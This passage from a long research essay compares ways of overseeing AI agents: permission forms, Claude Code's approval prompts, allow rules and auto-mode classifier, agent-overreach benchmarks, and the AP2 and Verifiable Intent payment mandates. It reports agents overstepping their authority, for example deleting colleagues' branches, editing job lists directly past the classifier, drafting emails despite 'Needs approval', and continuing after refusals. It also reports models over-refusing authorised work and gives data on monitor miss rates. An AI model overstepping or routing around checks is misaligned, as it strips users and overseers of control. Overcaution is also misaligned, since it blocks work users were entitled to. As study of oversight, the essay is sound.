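*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different set of designs, also suggests that people are not very good at stopping an agent once it has proposed something. In the study, 48 people supervised an agent on live websites in four ways. The method of supervision more reliably affected how often problematic actions came up than whether people corrected the ones they saw. Problematic actions were rarer under the methods built around a plan.

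### Task authorization and personal preference

Yan judges each action by whether the assigned task required it (task authorization) and by whether the participant wanted the assistant to do that kind of thing automatically, after asking, or never (personal preference). These standards can conflict. The task required the ride to the airport, but the user might still want to be asked before the assistant spends $35. The user might also be glad of a call to the airport, even though the task didn't require one.

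It makes sense to separate whether an action exceeded the task from whether the user minded, because an assistant that reads someone's bank records uninvited has exceeded its task even if she doesn't mind. But the blocking rate uses only the first standard, so it counts every approved extra as a failure, including the ones people wanted. The answers about preference can't correct for this, because someone who says "Ask me first" may later approve or refuse. If a woman says it about spending and then agrees to the $12 insurance, the assistant has followed her preference exactly, but her approval still lowers her group's score.

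*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a different standard. It grades transcripts of agents at work and does not penalise an expansion of the task that the user explicitly approves along the way. By that standard, the 133 approved actions would not count against the assistant. Only the 15 that ran under "allow" rules would remain in question, because nobody had reviewed them individually. The other two groups had no such cases, so the rules group would still come last, but by a much smaller margin and because its rules were too broad.

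This second standard seems fairer for judging an agent, since the agent asked and got an answer, but it is too generous for judging a permission form because it treats a careless yes the same as a considered one. To tell them apart, we would need to know how people felt about the results. At the end of Yan's study, participants saw a list of every action that had gone ahead and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure, but Yan doesn't report their answers. If participants were fine with most of what they had approved, that would favour the view that they liked the actions, whereas frequent regret would make the case for committing in advance much stronger.

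### How much the result can support

The assistant's actions were scripted, and no one's money or messages were at risk. Seven unrequested actions out of 18 is also probably a high rate. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code's rate of overreach on harmless coding tasks was 0.0% when the prompt included what the agent was authorised to do, and 17.1% when it didn't. Coding tasks are a rough comparison at best, but people who rarely see overreach may be slower to spot it than Yan's participants were.

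Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, which left 34, 44 and 16 usable participants, and then recruited more people for the rules group alone. Over half of that group joined later. The later recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result, since the rules group did even worse among the first 94 people, blocking 25 points less than the approval group. But 16 people in the rules group is surprisingly few if the three groups were equally likely. More people may have abandoned the version with the extra step, and those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

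Testing several differences at once also raises the odds that one looks real by chance. After Yan corrected for this, the difference from the approval group was still statistically reliable, but the difference from the screening group was not. Yan had also predicted that rules would save time and bring outcomes closer to people's earlier preferences, but the results supported neither prediction.

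The groups differed in several ways besides who wrote the rules, including when people decided and which requests they saw. I therefore think the study is fairly good evidence that a form with four broad rules doesn't protect people by itself, but weak evidence that writing rules makes people less careful.

### Other designs

In July 2026, Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems. They divided each system into three steps: the user states a policy, the software turns it into a form it can apply, and the software enforces it. Some systems use more than one method at a step.

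| Step | Methods, from least to most user control (number of proposals) |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | No way to state one (5); plain language (6); security labels such as "private" (3); a choice of fixed options (5); structured rules (2); any program the user writes (1) |
| Turning it into an internal policy | No translation (1); AI predicts it from the request or context (7); AI translates what the user stated (4); a fixed translation (2); used exactly as stated (9) |
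| Enforcing it | Relies on the agent to comply (1); left to outside tools (1); AI judges compliance (3); AI writes checks for each request (3); AI writes checks once from the policy (1); automatic checks without AI (12); the user decides each time (3) |

Yan's form offers fixed options, like phone permissions. The software applies the rules as written, but a language model assigns each of the agent's tools to a category. Yan tested this categorization separately, since the participants' 18 actions had fixed categories that a person had checked. In simulations, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

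Michael and Roesner find three common aims among the proposals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None of the 21 fully achieves all three, and none proves that its enforcement works as intended.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most either asked for approval often or left the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. The Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when the user had set that action to "Needs approval", so choosing to be asked did not guarantee that the user would get to decide. Michael and Roesner reproduced this behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

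The commercial products were better than the proposals at letting people change their settings later, although Claude Cowork had no way to revoke an old session's access to a folder. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users revise or revoke a permission. Two others update their policies from the user's answers during a task but don't let her prevent or reverse the update, so a hurried "yes" could become a standing rule she didn't intend.

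## Coding agents: approval prompts, allow rules and automatic review

Yan's participants supervised an imaginary assistant for 11 minutes, whereas programmers who use coding agents may answer permission requests for hours at a time, often about work they care about. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it defers to the user by asking before most of these actions. Users can also write allow rules, which are standing rules that let particular commands run without a prompt. In auto mode, a second AI model reads the user's messages and judges whether she authorised Claude's next action. This is close to learned intent, except that the model looks for consent rather than predicting what she would like.

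Auto mode began as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that it has since become the starting mode on every plan, with a few exceptions. Judging by the experiments on medical forms and car configurators, many users will stay in auto mode just because it is already on.

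### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers use Git to keep track of changes to their code. A branch is a separate line of work, which a programmer may keep on her own computer, on a server she shares with colleagues, or both. Finished branches pile up. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The user didn't say whether "old" meant finished or just untouched for a while, or whether to delete anything from the server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

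In Manual mode, the command appears on her screen and doesn't run until she approves it. She doesn't have to define "old" beforehand, because she can react to a concrete proposal. But the command doesn't show who owns each branch or whether anyone still needs it. If the list of branches is generated only when the command runs, she won't see their names before she decides.

Allow rules can remove the prompt altogether. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, and a matching allow rule approves the command if nothing else has already decided it. Suppose the programmer got tired of approving every upload of her work and allowed all commands that begin with "git push". Git also uses "git push" to delete branches from a server, so her rule would let Claude delete shared branches, which she never decided to allow.

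In auto mode, the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, is supposed to block the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reasons: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks her. If she answers "delete fix-login and old-search from the server", the classifier can allow it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, an approval has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it covers only that one action unless she says it is a standing approval.

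### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To tell careful from careless approval, someone has to include a command that nobody should approve and see whether users approve it.

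In a test Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid professional testers, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

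The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. A user who clicks through prompts would therefore add little as a second check on auto mode.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted it. Programmers whose own files were at risk would probably do better. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

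Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not account for all of that drop, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, perhaps because the overreach was common and described in plain English.

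Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode led to such harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

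Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a subsequent survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee got used to seeing similar requests and "stopped caring", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

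In the same survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and they should have caught far more if they were this careful. Either programmers take more care with their own work, or they notice less than they think.

### Rules written to stop the prompts

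A programmer who is tired of approval prompts can write a rule to get rid of them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules hardly limit the agent. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files and run other commands. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the first reading is right, and about half did if the second is.

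Other users don't set rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Yan's participants did the reverse, choosing "ask" for most categories when they wrote their rules in advance. The timing may explain the difference. Someone who has just dismissed 30 prompts about Python can stop them most quickly with a rule that allows all Python programs. She may add it more out of annoyance than because of any view about what Python programs should be able to do.

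When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends her broad allow rules and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that only lets Claude run the project's tests, still apply, and the broad ones return when she leaves auto mode. Deny rules, by contrast, block commands in every mode. If she says "don't push" in conversation, the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban. Claude can't lift it by deciding that any condition she set has been met.

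A ban stated in conversation can still get lost. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, but when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it may remove the message that contained the ban. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

It makes sense to give a "no" more weight than a "yes" when people often say yes just to make the prompts go away. Another reason is that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it in the living-will studies.

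### How auto mode looks for consent

Claude can read files and edit the ones in its project without the classifier's approval, partly because those edits are easy to review afterwards in Git. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reasons it through before deciding. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. But this also means that if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

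Anthropic tested this system in March 2026 on actions from its own employees' sessions. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help by going beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

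In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

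The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower reasoning removed most of those wrong blocks but let more overeager actions through. Both effects may have come from looking harder for signs of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" may never have thought about the branch's history. If so, her message contains no decision about it, and a model that searches for one will sometimes infer a decision she didn't make.

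Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The tester study suggests that few people will review these changes well unless the approval requests for them look different from the rest.

### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse when Ji, Li and colleagues tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In each case, things the user is allowed to change sit next to similar things she isn't, such as a colleague's branch. Claude attempted 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81%).

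Of those 115 actions, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files, and when Claude couldn't find the proper command, it edited the lists directly. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%).

Claude deleted branches only through shell commands, so the classifier reviewed every deletion, but it let through 17 of the 22 unauthorised ones. It was more likely to block commands that deleted many branches at once, as in Anthropic's example, than a command that deleted one branch belonging to someone else. Claude safely completed 25% of the branch tasks both with auto mode on and with permission checks switched off.

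Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic tested on overreach from everyday work, while every request in AmPermBench is close to the limit of what the user allowed. The requests also didn't come from real users who could be asked what they meant, so the researchers had to decide what each ambiguous one permitted. In one, the user says a stale job "could use attention". The researchers treated this as permission to cancel the job, so blocking the cancellation counts as an error. But Anthropic tells the classifier to be conservative, for example by treating "can we fix this?" as a question and not an instruction. By that standard, some of the 32% were correct refusals.

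Anthropic has also changed auto mode since that test in April, so it might do better on the same test today. The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, and its rules also require it to block Claude from deleting certain resources that Claude didn't create, unless the user named them.

When the authorisation is clear, AI models tend to make the opposite mistake and hold back actions they should allow. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) gave models 106 workplace decisions along with the evidence needed to make them. Across 30 model configurations, the models held back 28.1% of the authorised actions and allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. For example, 24 of the 30 configurations held back a notice asking someone to repay a benefit, even though signed checks confirmed that the notice was lawful and correct.

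| Test | Who decided | Unsafe actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Auto mode | 11% | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | Auto mode's classifier | 70% | 32% |
| SteerBench-Work | 30 model configurations | 1% | 28% |

The tests differ too much to compare directly, but an automatic reviewer's error rate clearly depends on how much the user decided beforehand, as well as on how good the reviewer is.

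UnderSpecBench, in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests the agents themselves. The researchers switched off all confirmation and gave five combinations of model and coding tool 2,208 versions of 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches. Depending on the combination, the agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which an agent acted. Neither range can be compared with AmPermBench's 81%, which is the share of unauthorised actions that a permission system failed to stop.

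The agents did worst when they didn't know exactly what to act on. When the request named the exact object, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe and successful. When the request used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", only 9% were. The stakes barely affected how often agents acted. They did so 65.5% of the time when a mistake would stay contained and 64% when it could affect a shared or live system.

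Agents asked more questions when the object was unclear, but the software around the model also affected how often they asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool and in 10.5% inside another. The study used mostly small, older models, so current agents may do better. However, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, including some that would have established which branches the user meant.

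### Plans and single commands

In plan mode, Claude studies the code and proposes changes before making any. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

Some of this gap may be simple arithmetic. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject the whole plan over one of them. Suppose people object to each decision in a plan as rarely as they refuse a command, 3% of the time, and that their objections are independent. They would then reject a plan with 16 decisions this often:

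1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Users wouldn't have to read plans more carefully than commands. They also often reject a plan to revise it, since the option to keep planning lets them say what they want changed. So the 39% includes people who liked most of a plan.

Still, there are good reasons to expect people to read plans more closely than permission prompts. A user sees a plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and most of it is in ordinary language. A permission prompt interrupts the work to show her one step in technical notation, when she just wants the result. A plan can also help her work out what she wants, as a prototype does. When she reads "delete every branch untouched for 90 days, here and on the server", she may realise for the first time that she wants to keep the ones on the server. A prompt about a single command mostly gives her a chance to catch a mistake, and the testers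 were bad at catching mistakes.

Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A fairer test would put the same harmful step in a plan and in a single command and compare how often people catch it.

If people do judge plans better, agents should ask what to act on and how far to go while the user can still choose between alternatives. For the old branches, Claude could search the repository first, then show the user one list with each branch's owner, location and date of last change. She could cross off the ones she wants to keep. She couldn't have written that list in advance because she didn't know what was there. Her answer would replace a series of prompts and give the classifier the exact names it needs to recognise her consent.

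An approved plan won't cover everything that comes up later. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. If Claude finds halfway through deleting the branches that a colleague has just started using one of them again, it should check with the user before deleting that one.

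The scope of a refusal also has to be clear. One interviewee in the same study refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If our programmer refuses a command that deletes branches from the server, she may object to that command or to deleting anything there. The prompt could let her choose between "not this command" and "delete nothing on the server". If she chose the broader answer, she would be setting a standing rule in response to an actual case.

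## Payment mandates: purchases authorized before the item is known

In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier checks the user's conversation with Claude for her consent. A shop or bank can't do this when an AI agent tries to pay, because it hasn't seen the conversation and has no reason to trust the agent's account of it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, therefore has the user cryptographically sign a mandate, a record of what she has authorised. The shop and the bank can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the record since she signed it.

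If the user is present when the agent is ready to pay, she approves the exact purchase. Otherwise, she approves limits beforehand, and the agent buys something within them.

### Signing an order and signing limits

Suppose the woman going to Lisbon asks her assistant for two tickets to a concert there. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens if the tickets are already on sale and she has her phone in her hand. The assistant puts together an order, and the ticket seller signs it. She then sees the order on a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, so the assistant can't garble what she sees. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, which creates two signed mandates.

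The checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and the assistant sends it to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. Both mandates contain a code computed from the seller's order, which stops anyone from using the payment for a different order. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The seller checks that the checkout mandate matches its own order, then takes the payment.

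Both of these mandates are closed, meaning they apply to one particular transaction. An open mandate, which doesn't yet apply to any transaction, contains constraints that the eventual purchase must meet and identifies the agent that may use it.

Now suppose the tickets go on sale at 3 a.m. Before she goes to bed, the assistant tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. She reads them on the trusted surface and signs them. When the sale begins, the assistant assembles an order and the seller signs it. The assistant then signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment against her payment constraints, the seller checks the order against her checkout constraints, and the seller's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. Ordinary code has to make all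 these checks, and the purchase stops if one fails.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, and a sample mandate in its documentation lasts an hour. A short mandate avoids the problem of the nursing-home order that sat in a chart for seven years, because the user's wishes have little time to change. A short duration doesn't help if the user hadn't thought the limits through when she signed.

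*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of AP2's principles. But the assistant still has to infer what the buyer means by "close to the stage" and turn it into constraints, and AP2 doesn't specify how. The assistant now does this before she signs the mandate, when she can still correct it. That is a real improvement if she reads the mandate carefully, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was clearly shown to them.

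### Two tickets near the stage

In AP2's example of an absent user, someone wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of constraint, and its *Payment Mandate* defines eight.

| What she wants | Constraint type | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Line items | The order contains two items whose IDs are on her list, and nothing else |
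| The official box office | Allowed merchants; allowed payees | The seller and the payee are on her lists |
| At most $1,000 | Amount range | The final amount is within the limit |
| Her usual card | Allowed payment instruments | The card is on her list |
| Seats close to the stage | None | Nothing, unless the item IDs reflect it |

The other five payment constraints cover repeat purchases, a total budget for them, the payment service, the date of payment, and the link to the checkout mandate.

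The price limit works well because it applies to the final amount, so a $1,000 limit would block $940 tickets with $80 in fees. But the agent and the credential provider have to agree on units. AP2 defines the limit in cents, although one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the assistant wrote 1000 and meant dollars, the code would block anything over $10.

The seats are harder to specify. If the box office has separate IDs for the front blocks, say FRONT-A and FRONT-B, the assistant can list those two, but it can't list IDs that the seller hasn't published yet. If it leaves out the line-items constraint, two T-shirts from the box office's shop would also satisfy the mandate. AP2 lets a seller call the user back to confirm when her request isn't for a specific item, but she has to be awake to do so.

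Listing both blocks could also separate her from her friend, because the agent could buy one ticket in each. The check that AP2 suggests counts only the total number of tickets, so it would accept that purchase, although a definition in the same document seems to allow only one of the listed items.

Suppose she signs a mandate to buy two tickets in either front block, only from the box office, for at most $1,000. Three things then happen that she didn't think about.

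| Surprise | What the mandate does | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker tower hides half the stage from the seats | Silent, so the purchase goes through | The seller gives obstructed seats their own ID, which isn't on her list |
| The concert moves from Friday to Saturday before the sale | Silent, so the purchase goes through | The seller issues new IDs for Saturday, or the sale moves too and the mandate expires first |
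| A resale site offers front-block tickets for $900 | Blocks the purchase | The box office sells resale tickets itself, under the same IDs |

AP2's "execution date" constraint limits the date of the payment, not the date of the concert. Whether the buyer gets an obstructed view or the wrong day therefore depends on how the box office numbers its tickets, which she won't have considered. Economists would call this mandate an incomplete contract, and the agent is permitted to do whatever it leaves unspecified.

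The mandate also allows any choice within its limits. If one front block costs $990 and another costs $400, the assistant may buy either. She may not know how much being a few rows closer is worth to her until she sees the two prices, just as she didn't know what five hours in Madrid were worth.

A constraint that the seller's software doesn't recognise has the opposite effect from a gap. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the software to treat the constraint as failed, and the seller can then ask the user to approve the exact order. Companies can define new types of constraint, so someone could write one for "unobstructed view", but until box offices supported it, the decision would go back to her. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a draft proposal from August, suggests constraints on conditions outside the transaction. A rule about the concert's date might work similarly,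 provided a reliable source published the date in machine-readable form.

The seller checks whether the seats are the ones she listed, even though it wants the sale. The credential provider has no stake in which tickets she gets, but it checks the amount and the payee, not the seats. If the seller makes a mistake, the signed records may prove it later, but probably nobody else will notice at the time.

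### Verifiable Intent

In March, Mastercard's chief digital officer announced Verifiable Intent, a related project that Mastercard developed with Google, in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). Fourez describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Verifiable Intent also limits what each party sees, so a bank can confirm a payment without learning everything about the order.

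Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of up to three signed records. In the first, valid for about a year, the card provider links the user's card to a key on her device. She signs the second, which contains either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If she signed limits, the agent adds a third record with the details of what it bought, valid for about five minutes. Thirty days is long enough for her plans to change, so the shorter expiry that AP2 recommends seems wiser for most purchases.

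Under the specification, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant, but does not enforce descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which are included only for information. "Close to the stage" would be such a description.

Google and Mastercard have since contributed both projects to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. The alliance announced in April 2026 that it would develop standards for AI agents. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 covers how a user's consent is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent covers how others can prove it.

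### Following the rules and doing what she wanted

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) object to describing intent as "verified". They separate rule conformity (whether an action stays within the user's limits) from fidelity to intent (whether it does what she wanted). Software can check conformity before the purchase and confirm it afterwards from the amount charged. It can only estimate fidelity, and no later check can confirm the estimate, because nobody can observe what was in her mind. Her reaction afterwards is some evidence, but it also depends on how things turned out, since she may not mind the speaker tower if the concert is wonderful.

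Bhatia and Neuman accept that the cryptography in Verifiable Intent is sound, and that it doesn't claim to enforce open-ended instructions. They worry that the name will lead users, auditors and regulators to think it can enforce them. AP2's wording gives some support to this worry, because the specification describes constraints as a way to verify that a purchase matches "the User's intent", when the code can only verify that the purchase matches the constraints.

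Bhatia and Neuman treat intent as real but hidden. But if preferences are constructed, the woman may have had no intent about obstructed seats when she signed.

Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, to estimate how well it fits what the user wanted, presenting that estimate as uncertain. The harder an action is to undo, the more confident the system should be before going ahead. They admit that nobody knows how to set this confidence threshold properly, since users' feedback partly reflects what they will tolerate. A threshold that is too strict would also cause approval fatigue.

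A signed limit can be useful even if it captures intent poorly. If the assistant misunderstands the request or a dishonest website misleads it, the checks should still stop it from spending more than $1,000 on the order or paying an unlisted seller. Capping her total loss depends on another rule, which forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the seller or credential provider rejected the last attempt. Kaushik and Fourez also expect signed records to make disputes easier to resolve. If a payment to the resale site went through, her mandate would show that she hadn't allowed it.

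I find the reply convincing about losses, although a $1,000 limit still allows her to spend $980 on seats she dislikes. I find it less convincing about disputes. If she complains about the speaker tower, the record will show that she authorised two front-block tickets and that the box office sold her those. Without the mandate, she could have argued that she never approved the purchase. She may therefore lose the dispute because of the record in the cases where the constraints missed what she cared about. Neither specification covers how to resolve disputes, so how much weight a mandate will carry is still an open question.

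Blocking a purchase can also lose the user money. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's AI agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. Security software correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. Our traveller could face a similar loss if she had booked a non-refundable hotel for the concert and the mandate blocked the tickets because they cost $1,020. Bhatia and Neuman would let the user choose which loss to accept before the system abandons the task. She could tell the assistant in advance to phone her, even at 3 a.m., if the price is slightly over the limit.

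### Early use

There is little public evidence that people want to shop this way, and most of it comes from companies involved in agent payments. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post, describes a pilot with the bank Santander in March 2026. A person set up the authorisation, and an AI agent later made a payment through Mastercard's network without anyone stepping in. The pilot shows that the technology can complete a payment, but not that customers would trust it with their money. About six weeks after its release, the code repository for Verifiable Intent had 47 stars, which work like bookmarks, suggesting modest early interest even among developers. Kaushik cites analysts who expect agents to handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030, but these forecasts don't show that people want the service now.

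Yan's experiment is more independent, though it didn't test mandates. Participants rarely chose "allow" as a standing rule, which suggests that few people will give an agent broad permission. But permission to buy two tickets from one seller is much narrower than permission to spend money, and people may be more willing to grant it. A larger pilot could measure how often customers are unhappy with a purchase that met every constraint they signed.

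## Formal models: contracts with gaps and AI systems unsure what is wanted

The concert mandate had no term about speaker towers, so the buyer got whatever seats the box office's numbering allowed. Economists have studied such incomplete contracts for decades, and computer scientists have borrowed their ideas to describe AI systems that act on incomplete instructions. Most of these models assume that the principal has a definite preference but hasn't written it down. They give precise advice when that assumption holds, and we can identify where the advice stops working when it doesn't.

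### Why parties leave gaps

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this example to show that even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Neither side intends that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay if the peas are rotten.

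A contract may omit hurricanes because the parties didn't think of them or decided that discussing them wasn't worth the effort. The parties also leave out terms that a court couldn't check. They leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide. One side may also keep quiet about a problem because mentioning it would weaken its bargaining position.

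*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses "unforeseen" for an event that didn't come to mind when someone made a decision. This is different from considering the event and giving it no chance of happening, or being unable to imagine it. One sign that an event was unforeseen is that mentioning it can change her decision, even if the remark carries no information. If a friend tells the traveller that the cheap direct flights might or might not sell out, she learns nothing about the odds, but she may well rewrite her $400 limit.

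Many unforeseen events don't matter, though. Someone choosing a route to work doesn't need to think about roadworks or ambulances if she knows roughly how long each route takes.

### Foreseeing payoffs instead of events

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, used a similar idea to challenge the whole field. They argued that people care about events only because of how the events affect their well-being. If two parties can forecast their possible payoffs and the probability of each, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. Under certain conditions, this contract serves them as well as one that describes every event in advance. Economists call this result the irrelevance theorem.

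The difficulty is getting people to tell the truth when they fill in the details. Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) describes a contract that would give them reason to. A seller develops a product that neither side can describe yet, and the price will depend partly on how much the buyer later says it is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $100 to her, but she reports $60 to get a lower price. The seller knows the true value and can challenge her. She then pays a fine and must choose between buying the product for $80 and no deal. She would choose no deal if the product were really worth $60 to her, so buying it shows that she lied. If she chooses no deal, the challenge fails and the seller pays a fine twice as large as hers. Both sides therefore do best by being honest.

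The theorem holds only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate or, failing that, dislike risk. Maskin doesn't suggest that real contracts look like this one, and he concedes that people may not be able to forecast their payoffs. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) discusses the field's underlying tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they face obstacles to writing complete contracts.

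Constructed preferences make the forecasting problem worse. The traveller has to foresee roughly how much her options will be worth to her, though she doesn't have to foresee a stop in Madrid. If that worth will depend on how her assistant words a message, she would have to forecast the message too. Maskin's contract also detects lies by comparing a stated value with a choice, and the two conflicted in the betting experiments. An honest buyer who said $60 and then found she would rather pay $80 than go without would be fined for lying.

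The theorem is more convincing for a manufacturer buying parts, whose payoff is a profit its accountants can estimate, and least convincing for personal choices that someone has never faced.

### The value of keeping options open

Someone who can't forecast her tastes can put off the choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between sets of options, or menus, when they will pick one item later. He showed that a person who values larger menus in a certain way behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's value of a menu A as a sum over those possible tastes:

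V(A) = Σ π(s) × max uₛ(x)

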